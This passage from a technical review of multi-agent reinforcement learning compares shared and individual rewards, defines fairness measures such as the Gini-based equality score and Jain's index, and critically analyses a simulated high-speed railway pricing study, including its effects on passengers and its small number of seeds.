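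$$A_g = \frac{R_g - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R}$$

Here $R_g$ is the reward of team $g$, and $\bar{R}$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation over the eight teams. The method does not divide credit within a team. Behaviour common in successful teams and rare in failed ones becomes more likely, while the updates for behaviour common to both cancel out.

In one task, each agent held a private number and the team had to list all four in order. Teams with the shared reward succeeded 93 per cent of the time. Teams whose members were rewarded only for their own correct list succeeded 13 per cent of the time, with the same messaging tools. An agent with an individual reward gains nothing by sending its number, because doing so helps only its teammates. As training went on, more of these agents read the others' messages before sending anything, and many stopped sending altogether. The shared reward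 removed this free riding, and by the end of training about 80 per cent of the shared-reward teams had settled on one broadcast per agent.

The second task was to find the exit of a branching maze, which any agent could do alone. Jha and colleagues found no significant difference between the two rewards on this task. A message about a dead end helps every agent search, including those rewarded only for reaching the exit themselves. The experiments covered two tasks, with small models and one training run per condition, but the 80-point gap on the first task is unlikely to be due to chance.

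*Avalon-M1* applied a common advantage on a much larger scale. One agent acts as chief executive and hires up to eight specialists, all copies of a 120-billion-parameter model. Every token in the organisation gets the same advantage, with no estimate of each agent's contribution. Over 200 training steps, the average score on 16 benchmarks not used in training rose from 46.3 to 51.8 per cent. After training, the organisation with eight specialists beat the same model working alone on 12 of the 16 benchmarks, and its mean lead across all 16 was 3.6 points. Much of that lead came from extra computation, since a single agent allowed to write as much text recovered about four fifths of it.

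These results show that a flat team reward can train agents through episodes lasting hours, but not that it beats individual credit, which would require comparing the two. Zarov and colleagues report that long episodes, many agents and a wide variety of tasks all make the training signal noisier, so they needed large batches of attempts to average the noise out. They are unsure whether the approach alone would scale to hundreds of agents.

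A smaller medical system also does well when its agents share one reward. *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (Baba, Kishikawa and Kodera, 2026) assigns three agents to different regions of a chest X-ray and a fourth to combine their findings into a report. Only the final report earns a reward, and all four agents receive the same advantage from it. Before joint training, the model produced worse reports in this workflow than it did alone. After joint training, the team scored 0.544 on a measure of correctly identified findings, compared with 0.494 for the original model alone.

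*SHARP*, a method that estimates each agent's contribution, takes the other side. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) applies it to a planner that splits up a question and workers that use tools to answer the parts. It starts from the Shapley value, a concept from game theory that averages what a member adds to every possible subgroup of the team. Since computing this in full would take too long, SHARP removes one worker $m$ from a finished attempt $\tau$ and checks whether the answer is still correct:

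$$c_m = R(\tau) - R(\tau^{\setminus m})$$

The planner's credit depends on the average of its workers' positive contributions. Each agent's total reward combines its own credit with the team's result and a score for valid tool use.

On four question-answering benchmarks, SHARP averaged 32.56, against 30.81 for MATPO, a comparable method that rewards every agent only for the team's result. The lead ranged from almost 4 points on one benchmark to 0.2 on another. Part of this lead may come from SHARP's tool score, which is unrelated to dividing credit between agents.

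Removing one agent at a time can also misstate each agent's contribution. If two workers find the same correct fact, the team would still succeed if either were removed, so both get zero credit. If the team needs both workers to find the answer, each gets the full credit of 1. The full Shapley value would be one half for each worker in both cases.

### Which tasks suit which reward

The first thing to consider is how the agents depend on one another, because more training can't make up for an effect that the reward omits. In the maze, agents that helped others also helped themselves, so independent rewards hurt performance little or not at all. In the number task, helping brought the helper no reward, and the team failed without a shared reward. Supply chains are closer to the number task, since a company that saves money by holding less stock can leave its customers short.

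How much a shared reward hurts performance depends on the number of agents. In the studies of supply chains and language models, teams of up to nine agents learned from a shared reward, but fleets of up to 26 drones had serious trouble doing so. These results don't show that the limit lies between 9 and 26 agents, because the tasks and algorithms differed and the drone experiment also changed the size of the grid.

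A shared reward is easier to learn from when it is frequent. A team rewarded after every step can link each reward to a few recent actions, whereas a single reward at the end of a long episode has to cover thousands of decisions by every member. Larger batches can compensate for infrequent rewards, as with *Avalon-M1*, if the designer has enough compute.

Independent rewards work best when each agent's contribution is easy to separate from the others', as with a drone's work on a turbine. When two agents produce a result and neither could have produced any of it alone, the designer has to choose a rule for dividing the credit, and the agents will learn to satisfy that rule. Combining shared and independent rewards is often a reasonable compromise. Both the drones' individual reward and SHARP kept a component that depended on the whole team's success.

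Railway pricing has few agents and a reward after every day of sales, so the noise in a shared reward should be manageable. The operators are also strongly interdependent. Each operator's profit is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to what that operator adds to total profit, because it also rises when the operator takes passengers from a rival. If the aim is the highest total profit, these features favour the shared reward.

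## When does maximising total reward lead to equal outcomes?

A shared reward trains agents to maximise total profit, but the firms behind them may still earn very different amounts. The agents all receive the same reward, and the firms could equalise their profits afterwards by paying each other. Whether profits are equal before any such payment has to be tested empirically.

Fairness measures therefore have to use the profits. Albrecht and colleagues note that these measures add nothing when applied to a reward that all agents share.

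### What a sum leaves out

The sum of profits, $W = \sum_i x_i$, weights every firm's profit equally. Moving money from one firm to another leaves $W$ unchanged, so an agent trained on $W$ has no reason to prefer one division of a given total to another. For example, profits of (1, 5), (2, 4) and (3, 3) all add to 6. The sum also rises whenever one firm gains more than another loses, so (7, 0) has a higher total than (3, 3).

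Albrecht and colleagues prove that a joint policy with the highest total reward is Pareto-optimal, which means no agent could earn more without another earning less. This is a weak guarantee, since an outcome in which one agent earns all the reward can also be Pareto-optimal.

### Measures of fairness

The equality score that Villarrubia-Martin and colleagues use is one minus the Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality in economics. For $N$ firms with profits $x_1, \dots, x_N$, it is

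$$E = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} |x_i - x_j|}{2N \sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i}$$

The numerator adds up the profit gaps between all pairs of firms, counting each pair twice. With two firms, the formula reduces to

$$E = 1 - \frac{|x_1 - x_2|}{2(x_1 + x_2)}$$

Equal profits give a score of 1. As long as no firm makes a loss, the lowest possible score is $1/N$, which occurs when one firm earns everything. For two firms, the score therefore ranges from 0.5 to 1, so 0.70 is closer to the minimum than the maximum.

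Jain's index comes from network engineering, where it shows whether users get a fair share of a system's resources. *Improving Multi-agent Coordination by Learning to Estimate Contention* (2021) gives it as

$$J = \frac{\left(\sum_i x_i\right)^2}{N \sum_i x_i^2}$$

If $k$ of $N$ firms earn the same and the rest earn nothing, Jain's index $J$ is $k/N$, which makes it easy to interpret. The equality score and Jain's index always rank outcomes in the same order when there are two firms, but they can disagree when there are three. For example, profits of (0, 12, 12) have a higher equality score than (1, 9, 14) (0.67 against 0.64) but a lower Jain's index (0.67 against 0.69). *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) reports both, which guards against conclusions that depend on the choice of index.

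Neither index depends on total profit, so profits of (1, 1) and (100, 100) both score 1. Other measures reflect both the total and how it is divided. The simplest is the profit of the worst-off firm, which *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists as minimum welfare. This measure ignores every other firm's profit, so (2, 2) and (2, 100) score the same.

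Nash welfare is the product of the profits, or in some versions the $N$th root of the product. Among outcomes with the same total, the product is highest when all profits are equal. For example, (1, 5), (2, 4) and (3, 3) have products of 5, 8 and 9. A 10 per cent rise in any firm's profit raises the product by 10 per cent. *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2022) recommends Nash welfare because it satisfies attractive axioms. However, it works badly with zeros and losses. Albrecht and colleagues point out that if one agent's return is zero, the product is zero whatever the others receive.

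### Game A: a price war

Two small games show how a shared reward can raise or lower equality. In game A, two firms each choose a high or a low price. The first number in each pair is firm 1's profit, and the second is firm 2's.

| | Firm 2 high | Firm 2 low |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 high** | (6, 5) | (1, 7) |
| **Firm 1 low** | (8, 0) | (4, 1) |

If each agent learns from its own firm's profit, both choose the low price, because it earns each firm more whatever the other charges. Firm 1 earns 8 instead of 6 if firm 2's price is high, and 4 instead of 1 if it is low. Firm 2 earns 7 instead of 5 if firm 1's price is high, and 1 instead of 0 if it is low. With both prices low, firm 1 earns 4 and firm 2 earns 1, which gives an equality score of 0.70.

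The total is 11 if both firms keep prices high, 8 if one cuts, and 5 if both do. Because each cut lowers the total by 3, agents with a shared reward keep both prices high. The firms then earn (6, 5), with a score of 0.95. Both earn more than in the price war, but customers pay the high price.

The profits became more equal because the price war had hurt the weaker firm more. Ending it brings firm 1 an extra 2 and firm 2 an extra 4. A shared reward doesn't guarantee this. Suppose that high prices gave (10, 1) instead of (6, 5). All four totals would stay the same, so agents with a shared reward would learn the same behaviour. Agents with independent rewards would still end up at (4, 1), because firm 2 would do better with a low price whatever firm 1 charged, and firm 1's best reply to a low price is a low price. Sharing the reward would then lower the score from 0.70 to 0.59, and firm 1 would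 get the whole gain.

### Game B: a rich site and a poor site

In game B, two agents each choose a site to work at. The rich site yields 10 and the poor site yields 2, and agents at the same site split its yield equally.

| | Agent 2 rich | Agent 2 poor |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 rich** | (5, 5) | (10, 2) |
| **Agent 1 poor** | (2, 10) | (1, 1) |

With independent rewards, both agents go to the rich site because each earns more there whatever the other does. An agent at the rich site earns 5 instead of 2 if the other agent is also there, and 10 instead of 1 if the other is at the poor site. They earn 5 each, which gives a score of 1, but nobody collects the 2 at the poor site. The highest total is 12, with one agent at each site, which gives a score of 0.67.

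*Entangled N-photon states for fair and optimal social decision making* (2020) describes the same conflict for two users choosing between slot machines. If both always pick the better machine, they receive equal rewards, but their total falls.

The table applies the measures to the outcomes of both games.

| Outcome | Total | Equality score | Jain's index | Worst-off | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
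| A, own profit: (4, 1) | 5 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 1 | 4 |
| A, total profit: (6, 5) | 11 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 5 | 30 |
| B, own reward: (5, 5) | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5 | 25 |
| B, best total: (10, 2) | 12 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 2 | 20 |

In game A, the outcome of the shared reward scores best on every measure. In game B, (10, 2) has the higher total, but (5, 5) scores better on all the other measures. To find how much weight the poorer agent needs for (5, 5) to score higher, we can use the generalised Gini function, a weighted sum that gives lower results at least as much weight as higher ones. If the poorer agent has weight $w$ and the richer one $1-w$, then (5, 5) is worth 5 and (10, 2) is worth $10 - 8w$, so the equal outcome scores higher when $w$ exceeds 5/8. Equal weights reproduce the ranking by total, and a weight of 1 on the poorer agent gives minimum welfare.

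If the game repeats, the agents could take turns at the rich site. Each would then earn an average of 6 a round, which splits the maximum total of 12 equally. But a shared reward gives them no reason to take turns, because the total is 12 whichever agent has the rich site. Once training has settled on fixed places, the gap between the agents' accumulated rewards grows with every round.

### Equality from an algorithm's limits

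VDN trains on the total reward but may not find the best total in game B. Its estimate is a sum, so the losses from separate departures from the best joint action add up, as *Fixing Incomplete Value Function Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives for any number of agents. Game A has this property exactly, since each price cut lowers the total by 3 and two lower it by 6. Game B lacks it because, starting with both agents at the poor site, the first move to the rich site raises the total from 2 to 12 and the second lowers it to 10.

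*The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) analyses a similar problem with two maintenance agents that each decide whether to repair a component of a system with built-in redundancy. Because the game has a single step, VDN's training amounts to choosing the components that minimise

$$\sum_{a_1, a_2} \left( Q_1(a_1) + Q_2(a_2) - r(a_1, a_2) \right)^2$$

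where $r(a_1, a_2)$ is the team's reward. If all joint actions are equally common in the data, the best fit for each one is agent 1's average for its action, plus agent 2's average for its action, minus the overall average.

In game B, the total reward averages 11 when a given agent is at the rich site (the mean of 10 and 12) and 7 when it is at the poor site (the mean of 12 and 2). The overall average is 9, so the fitted values are $11 + 11 - 9 = 13$ when both agents are at the rich site, $11 + 7 - 9 = 9$ when there is one at each site, and $7 + 7 - 9 = 5$ when both are at the poor site.

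| Joint action | True total | VDN's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Both rich | 10 | 13 |
| Agent 1 rich, agent 2 poor | 12 | 9 |
| Agent 1 poor, agent 2 rich | 12 | 9 |
| Both poor | 2 | 5 |

VDN sends both agents to the rich site, where each earns 5, for a total of 10. The rewards are equal only because VDN missed the best total, which is 12. A method that learned a separate value for each joint action would have chosen the one with a total of 12, which gives the agents unequal rewards.

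QMIX also sends both agents to the rich site on these data. Under its monotonicity condition, the closest fit assigns a value of about 11.3 to every joint action that puts at least one agent at the rich site, and 2 to the one that puts both at the poor site. QMIX can represent this gap only if each agent's individual value function ranks the rich site first, so both agents go there.

Inaccurate value estimates don't always lead to a bad choice. In one of Albrecht and colleagues' games, the team receives 10 if both agents choose B and 0 otherwise. VDN estimated the 10 at about 7.5 and the zeros at between −2.4 and 2.6, but both its agents still chose B. In the harder game where QMIX settled on a joint action worth 6 instead of 11, VDN settled on one worth 5.

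VDN's result also depends on which joint actions the agents have tried. *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization* (2020) treats this kind of learning as a weighted least-squares problem and shows that each component in effect compares an agent's action with that agent's usual action in the data. Suppose agent 1 is usually at the rich site and agent 2 at the poor one, and they rarely switch sites at the same time. The fit is then nearly exact for the three joint actions that occur often enough to matter: 12 for the usual one, 10 if only agent 2 moves, and 2 if only agent 1 moves. VDN therefore keeps the agents where they are, at (10, 2). The same algorithm with the same reward can produce a score of 1 or 0.67, depending on its data.

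Agents can also end up equal because they have no way to play different roles. If both use one network, with the same observations and no label to tell them apart, they have the same probability $p$ of choosing the rich site. If they choose independently, their expected total is

$$10p^2 + 24p(1-p) + 2(1-p)^2$$

The maximum expected total reward is about 10.3, at $p = 5/6$. Each agent expects half of it, so their expected rewards are equal, but the total is well short of 12.

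Equal profits under a shared reward therefore don't show that the best joint plan divides profits equally. It is useful to check whether another method finds a higher total and how it divides that total. In the railway study, a single agent controlling every service earned more in total than VDN and divided the profits less equally.

### Joint profit when costs differ

Firms with different costs give the clearest economic reason for the best total to be unequal. The economist Richard Schmalensee analysed the problem in 1987, and Lechner (2017), in *Competition vs. Collusion with asymmetric costs in Cournot Duopoly*, works through his model in detail. Two firms sell the same product and each chooses how much to produce. The price is $P = 1 - Q$, where $Q$ is their combined output, and firm $i$ pays a constant cost $c_i$ per unit. If each firm maximises its own profit given the other's output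 (Cournot competition), it produces

$$q_i = \frac{1 - 2c_i + c_j}{3}$$

and earns a profit of $q_i^2$.

With costs of 0.3 and 0.5, the firms produce 0.3 and 0.1, the price is 0.60, and they earn 0.09 and 0.01. The equality score is 0.60. Joint profit is highest when firm 1 does all the production, because each unit of output moved from firm 2 to firm 1 saves 0.2 without changing the price. Firm 1 then produces the monopoly output of 0.35 and earns 0.1225, while firm 2 earns nothing.

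| | Competition | Highest joint profit |
|---|---|---|
| Output of firm 1 and firm 2 | 0.30 and 0.10 | 0.35 and 0 |
| Price | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Profit of firm 1 and firm 2 | 0.09 and 0.01 | 0.1225 and 0 |
| Total profit | 0.10 | 0.1225 |
| Equality score | 0.60 | 0.50 |

Total profit rises by more than a fifth, but the score falls to the lowest value possible for two firms, and buyers pay more. Firm 2 would not agree to this without compensation. Lechner notes that with unequal costs and no side payments, firms are unlikely to maximise the industry's total profit.

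The extreme result depends on constant unit costs. If each extra unit cost a firm more than the last, output would move to firm 1 only until the next unit cost the same at both firms, and firm 2 might stay in business. If both firms had the same constant unit cost, joint profit would not depend on how they divided production, so agents trained to maximise it could settle on any division, from an even split to one firm making everything.

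This mechanism does not operate in the railway simulation, which leaves out the cost of running trains. A real operator with old or half-empty trains could lose its services to a rival with lower costs if both were trained to maximise total profit.

### Equality and equity

Firm 1's larger profit under competition is not obviously unfair, since Firm 1 makes the product at a lower cost. Equality means everyone gets the same amount, while equity, in the everyday sense, means everyone gets what they are due, which may differ between firms.

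The case for equal division usually rests on the recipients being alike. *Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) starts from the principle of treating equals equally and assumes that all users are identical. This assumption may suit users of a network, but railway companies differ in size, costs and effort. The paper also uses "equity" in a narrower sense, for the principle that a transfer from a better-off user to a worse-off one makes an outcome fairer.

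If one operator runs nine trains and earns 90, and another runs one train and earns 10, their equality score is 0.60. Measured per train, both earn 10 and the score is 1. If each operator earned 50 instead, the smaller one would earn nine times as much per train. Costs are harder to judge than size. An operator that paid for efficient trains has a claim to the extra profit they bring, but the claim is weaker if it inherited them from a state monopoly. An equal split also ignores effort, since it gives an operator that neglects its service as much as one that works to attract passengers.

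Someone has to decide whether to compare profits per firm, per train or per euro invested, because the formula for the equality score does not determine this, and the choice may change which outcome looks fairest. Villarrubia-Martin and colleagues compare profits per firm, but acknowledge that real operators can differ in market influence. The operators in their study also serve different routes. A score of 1 is therefore not an obvious target for such a market.

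Another possibility is to compare what each firm gains or loses relative to competition. In game A, the firms gain 2 and 4 from sharing the reward, so both have a reason to accept it. In game B, one firm gains 5 and the other loses 3, so the second would have grounds to object even if nobody cared about equality as such.

### When sharing equalises and when it divides

How much a shared reward equalises outcomes depends partly on how unequal they would have been without it. In game B, independent rewards already produced equal results, so sharing could not raise the score. Sharing can equalise outcomes more when agents with independent rewards harm each other and the weaker one suffers most, as in the price war.

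It also matters how profits grow with activity. Suppose two identical operators have four trains to divide between them, and an operator with $q$ trains earns $f(q) = 10q - q^2$. Each additional train earns less than the last. An even split brings in 16 + 16 = 32, a split of three and one brings in 30, and giving all four to one operator brings in 24. In general, if returns diminish in this way,

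$$2f\left(\frac{q_1 + q_2}{2}\right) \geq f(q_1) + f(q_2)$$

so no uneven split between identical operators can beat the even one.

A fixed cost can reverse the result. If each operator has to pay 9 to run any trains, the even split earns 32 − 18 = 14, while a single operator with all four trains earns 24 − 9 = 15. Maximising the total now leaves one operator with nothing, although the two are identical.

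Diminishing returns don't produce equal profits when the operators differ. If we remove the fixed cost and give the second operator a weaker route, on which $q$ trains earn $6q - q^2$, the best split is three trains for the first operator and one for the second, with profits of 21 and 5. Maximising total profit equalises the operators' marginal profits, but it equalises the profits themselves only in special cases.

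Maximising total reward can lead to equal outcomes when competing sellers are similar. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) models two sellers that set prices and bid for the advertising slot at the top of a search page. The pair does best by bidding nothing and splitting the market evenly, because bids are a cost to both. In the paper's simulations, pricing agents learned to bid less, and when searching took shoppers a lot of effort, prices fell below the competitive level. Higher joint profit can therefore occur alongside equal outcomes for sellers and better outcomes for customers, whereas Schmalensee's two firms became less equal and charged more.

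Shared rewards tend to produce unequal outcomes when the group does best with some agents in low-reward roles or with no role. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports an accidental example from Harvest, a game in which agents gather apples that stop growing back if they pick too many. The group's total reward was very high in runs where one agent failed to learn and gathered nothing, because fewer agents were depleting the apples. To avoid counting such runs as successes, the paper also multiplies the total by the equality score. In game B, (5, 5) then scores 10 and (10, 2) scores 8.

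## What did the railway pricing study find?

In Villarrubia-Martin and colleagues' simulated railway market, agents with a shared reward earned 25 to 30 per cent more in total than independent learners, and their operators' profits were more equal. Passengers did worse under the shared reward in both scenarios, and in one of them about a tenth did not travel.

### The simulated market

Three operators sell tickets between four stations. Operator 1 runs trains from A to C. Operator 2 serves A–B and C–D, and operator 3 serves B–C and C–D. A passenger from A to C can take operator 1's direct train or change at B, which means buying tickets from operators 2 and 3. Operators 2 and 3 therefore depend on each other for passengers travelling from A to C, but compete for passengers between C and D.

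Each simulated passenger gives every possible journey a score, called its utility. In simplified form,

$$U = v - g(p) - h + \varepsilon$$

where $v$ is the appeal of the operator and the seat, $g(p)$ is the passenger's dislike of paying the price $p$, $h$ covers inconvenient times, long journeys and changes of train, and $\varepsilon$ is a random term. Passengers take the journey with the highest utility if it is above zero, and otherwise stay at home. The functions differ between types of passenger, so the same fare can put off a student and hardly matter to a business traveller.

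Fares can change by up to 25 per cent a day, and these changes compound. Five maximum rises in a row triple a fare, and five maximum cuts reduce it to less than a quarter of its starting level.

The first scenario, Business, lasts five days and has 110 passengers on average, all fairly insensitive to price. The second, Business & Student, lasts seven days and has 220. Of these, 60 per cent are business travellers and 40 per cent are students, who care a lot about price and tend to book late.

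Villarrubia-Martin and colleagues trained each method for 200,000 episodes and repeated the training three times with different random seeds, which determine the chance events in a run. Besides IQL-SAC, VDN-SAC and MADDPG, they tested MAAC (multi-actor attention critic), in which each agent's critic learns how much weight to give each of the other agents. Only VDN-SAC used a shared reward. They used random price changes as a baseline.

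### Total profit and how the operators divided it

The tables give the mean and standard deviation of the three runs, with "profit" again meaning revenue.

**Business**

| Method | Total profit | Equality score | Passenger utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 5,061 ± 130 | 0.705 ± 0.00 | 7.94 ± 0.01 |
| IQL-SAC | 6,487 ± 414 | 0.685 ± 0.01 | 7.31 ± 0.14 |
| VDN-SAC | 8,127 ± 393 | 0.733 ± 0.00 | 6.51 ± 0.12 |
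| MAAC | 5,636 ± 159 | 0.625 ± 0.02 | 7.68 ± 0.06 |
| MADDPG | 6,433 ± 3,446 | 0.773 ± 0.09 | 7.00 ± 1.90 |

**Business & Student**

| Method | Total profit | Equality score | Passenger utility | Passengers travelling (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8,626 ± 39 | 0.777 ± 0.00 | 6.24 ± 0.12 | 91.10 ± 0.86 |
| IQL-SAC | 7,884 ± 94 | 0.756 ± 0.01 | 8.41 ± 0.06 | 99.93 ± 0.01 |
| VDN-SAC | 10,268 ± 29 | 0.897 ± 0.01 | 5.27 ± 0.13 | 89.28 ± 1.32 |
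| MAAC | 9,098 ± 2,918 | 0.702 ± 0.14 | 6.33 ± 3.37 | 79.60 ± 17.67 |
| MADDPG | 6,517 ± 2,310 | 0.719 ± 0.09 | 7.89 ± 3.54 | 86.22 ± 15.39 |

In the second scenario, IQL-SAC earned 9 per cent less than random pricing. The agents may have failed to learn, or they may have entered a price war like the one in game A. One way to find out would be to freeze two of the agents and see whether the third could still raise its own profit, but Villarrubia-Martin and colleagues did not include such a test.

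Much of the inequality comes from the network, because the operators have different routes to sell. Even random pricing scored only 0.705 and 0.777 for profit equality in the two scenarios. IQL-SAC made profits slightly less equal than random pricing did in both. VDN-SAC improved on random pricing by 0.028 in Business and 0.120 in Business & Student.

With three firms, the equality score $E$ converts directly into the gap between the richest and the poorest, as a share of total profit:

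$$\frac{x_{\max} - x_{\min}}{\sum_i x_i} = \frac{3}{2}(1 - E)$$

In Business & Student, the gap between the richest and poorest operators' mean scores is about 37 per cent of the total under IQL-SAC and 15 per cent under VDN-SAC. In money, it falls from about 2,900 to 1,600. In Business, the gap falls only from 47 to 40 per cent of the total, and because the total is larger under VDN-SAC, the gap in money rises from about 3,100 to 3,300. The evidence that the shared reward brought the operators closer together therefore comes almost entirely from Business & Student.

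Villarrubia-Martin and colleagues write that VDN-SAC was the most equal method in both scenarios. Their figures contradict this for Business, where MADDPG has the higher mean, 0.773 against 0.733, although MADDPG's runs varied too much to establish that it leads. The similar profits under MADDPG also had an undesirable cause, since operator 1 did badly, which eased the competition for the other two.

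### What passengers paid

All passengers in the Business scenario travelled under each of these methods. The extra 25 per cent that VDN-SAC earned over IQL-SAC therefore came entirely from passengers paying more, and their mean utility fell from 7.31 to 6.51.

In Business & Student, higher fares also kept people off the trains. Nearly everyone travelled under IQL-SAC, but about 11 per cent stayed at home under VDN-SAC. If they were all students, more than a quarter of the students did not travel. Revenue per traveller was 46 per cent higher under VDN-SAC than under IQL-SAC, and mean utility was 5.27 rather than 8.41.

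Replacing IQL-SAC with VDN-SAC made outcomes fairer between operators but worse for passengers in both scenarios. A price war can explain both effects, since it gives passengers cheap tickets and can hurt some operators far more than others. But a designer can't infer one kind of fairness from the other, because MADDPG's Business runs had higher mean equality and passenger utility than VDN-SAC's, although both measures varied widely between runs.

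The size of the harm depends on the baseline. Compared with random pricing, VDN-SAC earned 19 per cent more in the second scenario and lost less than 2 per cent of passengers. Neither random fares nor IQL-SAC's fares realistically represent what passengers pay today.

A later study in the same simulator, *Relational Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Pricing in High-Speed Railway Markets* (Villarrubia-Martin, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues, 2026), uses a better baseline, comparing learned prices with fixed fares. It models two larger markets, with three and four operators, and rewards each agent for its own revenue. Its best method, RACHE, represents each train service and its links to competing and connecting services as a graph.

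| Market and pricing | Total revenue | Passengers travelling (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Three operators, fixed fares | 31,309 | 70.67 |
| Three operators, RACHE | 41,036 | 63.46 |
| Four operators, fixed fares | 40,950 | 63.22 |
| Four operators, RACHE | 53,831 | 53.55 |

RACHE raised revenue by 31 per cent in both markets, and fewer people travelled. Independent rewards do not guarantee the low fares that IQL-SAC produced, and agents that learn more effectively may charge more under the same rewards. The 2026 study has no shared-reward baseline or equality score, so it can't show whether the equalising effect would hold in a larger market.

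### One agent pricing every train

Villarrubia-Martin and colleagues also let a single agent set all the fares, as a monopolist would. They used two algorithms for this, SAC and TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient).

| Method | Total profit | Equality score | Passenger utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| VDN-SAC, three agents | 10,268 | 0.897 | 5.27 |
| SAC, one agent | 10,520 | 0.881 | 5.30 |
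| TD3, one agent | 13,403 | 0.728 | 3.15 |

VDN-SAC comes very close to the SAC monopolist on all three measures. Both use the same underlying algorithm and maximise the operators' combined revenue. Judging by these figures, the three agents with a shared reward priced like one company.

TD3 had the same objective as SAC but earned 27 per cent more by charging fares that only business travellers would accept. 59.99 per cent of passengers travelled, and none were students. TD3's total profit was the highest in the scenario, but passenger utility was the lowest, and profits were less equal than under random pricing.

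TD3 was trained to maximise the same total profit as VDN-SAC but divided it much less equally, which weakens the explanation that VDN-SAC's profits were equal because its reward was shared. VDN-SAC earned only 77 per cent as much as TD3, and with further improvement it might have moved towards TD3's prices and inequality. In Business, however, TD3's higher total came with little loss of equality, as its equality score was 0.725 and VDN-SAC's was 0.733.

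TD3's result also shows a third kind of unfairness, between groups of passengers. Mean utility and the share of passengers travelling cannot show that one group has lost all access to the trains, so the results have to be broken down by passenger type.

### Coordination without a shared reward

Two of the MADDPG runs differed only in their random seed, yet one ended with a total profit of 2,503 and the other with 7,856. In the poorer run, all three agents gave the largest possible price cut a probability of 0.2 in every market and otherwise left fares alone. In the richer run, the agents' choices differed by route:

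| Operator and route | Price change in the richer run, with probability 0.2 |
|---|---|
| Operator 1, A–C | Largest increase |
| Operator 2, A–B | Largest cut |
| Operator 2, C–D | Largest increase |
| Operator 3, B–C | Largest increase |
| Operator 3, C–D | Largest increase |

Villarrubia-Martin and colleagues see cooperation in the connecting journey from A to C. Operator 2 lowers its fare on the first leg and operator 3 raises its fare on the second, so the price of the whole trip stays balanced. They describe the behaviour on A–C and C–D as competitive.

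The same pattern could also be closer to tacit collusion than to useful cooperation. Operators 2 and 3 compete directly on C–D, and both raised their fares there. Four of the five fares could only rise or stay the same. The higher profit may come more from rivals no longer undercutting each other than from a better connection at B. Under either interpretation, the agents had separate rewards, so prices can become coordinated without a shared reward.

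Both published run totals fit the Business scenario, where MADDPG's mean was 6,433. The third run must have earned about 8,940 for the three to average that, and these three totals also reproduce the reported standard deviation of 3,446. The best MADDPG run, with independent rewards, therefore earned 10 per cent more than the average VDN-SAC run.

Two of the three attempts succeeded, but three attempts are too few to estimate reliably how often such coordination would emerge. MADDPG's agents also trained with centralised critics, which an operator training its agent alone would not have.

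### What three seeds and default settings can establish

Although each method was run only three times, some of the differences are too large to attribute to chance. If the results are roughly normally distributed, the 95 per cent confidence interval for VDN-SAC's lead over IQL-SAC in Business runs from about 700 to 2,600. In the second scenario, the lead of 2,384 is much larger than the variation between runs, and so is the difference in equality.

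Other comparisons fail this test. By the same calculation, MAAC's true mean in Business & Student could be anywhere between about 1,800 and 16,300. Villarrubia-Martin and colleagues count MAAC among the methods that beat random pricing there, but three runs are too few to support that conclusion.

Small standard deviations may also be misleading. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes experiments, published in 2018, in which changing only the seed produced learning curves that did not overlap. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained single agents on eight simulated movement tasks with up to 20 seeds. The 95 per cent interval extended about 40 per cent of the mean to either side with three seeds, and about 22 per cent with five. On two tasks, the interval was wider with 20 seeds than with three, because the first three runs had happened to give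 similar results. These percentages do not carry over to railway pricing, which is a different problem, but VDN-SAC's standard deviation of 29 could also be small because its runs happened to agree.

Villarrubia-Martin and colleagues ran every algorithm with its default settings to standardise the comparison, but the defaults may suit one algorithm and not another, a problem that more seeds would not fix. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) found that settings such as learning rates mattered more than the choice between MADDPG and two other algorithms in 9 of 18 tasks. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) found that careful tuning often changed the ranking of algorithms that learn from fixed datasets.

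SAC's default settings are a particular concern. The algorithm adds a bonus for random actions, with a fixed weight of 0.2 in this study, and too much randomness could reduce an agent's profit. This may partly explain why SAC earned less than TD3. IQL-SAC and VDN-SAC used the same weight, which makes the comparison between them more even than the others, but the best weight for an agent rewarded only for its own profit may not be the best for a team. The two methods also differ in both their mode of training and their reward.

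Two scenarios on one small network are also a narrow basis for a general claim. Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, reanalysed earlier StarCraft experiments in which QMIX had outperformed VDN across 14 maps. When they kept only six maps, the difference disappeared. A different set of railway routes could likewise change which method looks best.

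### What missing costs do to the results

Running trains costs nothing in the simulator, so an agent can never lose money by selling a ticket cheaply. Price wars can therefore go further than real operators could afford. Villarrubia-Martin and colleagues acknowledge that daily revenue rewards may encourage predatory pricing, in which an operator cuts fares sharply to take its rivals' customers. If so, the model may exaggerate how much independent learners lose by competing, and therefore how much a shared reward helps.

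Costs would change the equality scores too, even if fares stayed the same. If each operator paid 1,000 per episode to run its trains, the gaps between operators would not change, but the total would shrink by 3,000, so each gap would be a larger share of the total. In Business & Student, VDN-SAC's score would then fall from 0.897 to about 0.85, and IQL-SAC's from 0.756 to about 0.61. But if the operator with the highest revenue also had the most expensive trains, profits could be more equal than revenues.

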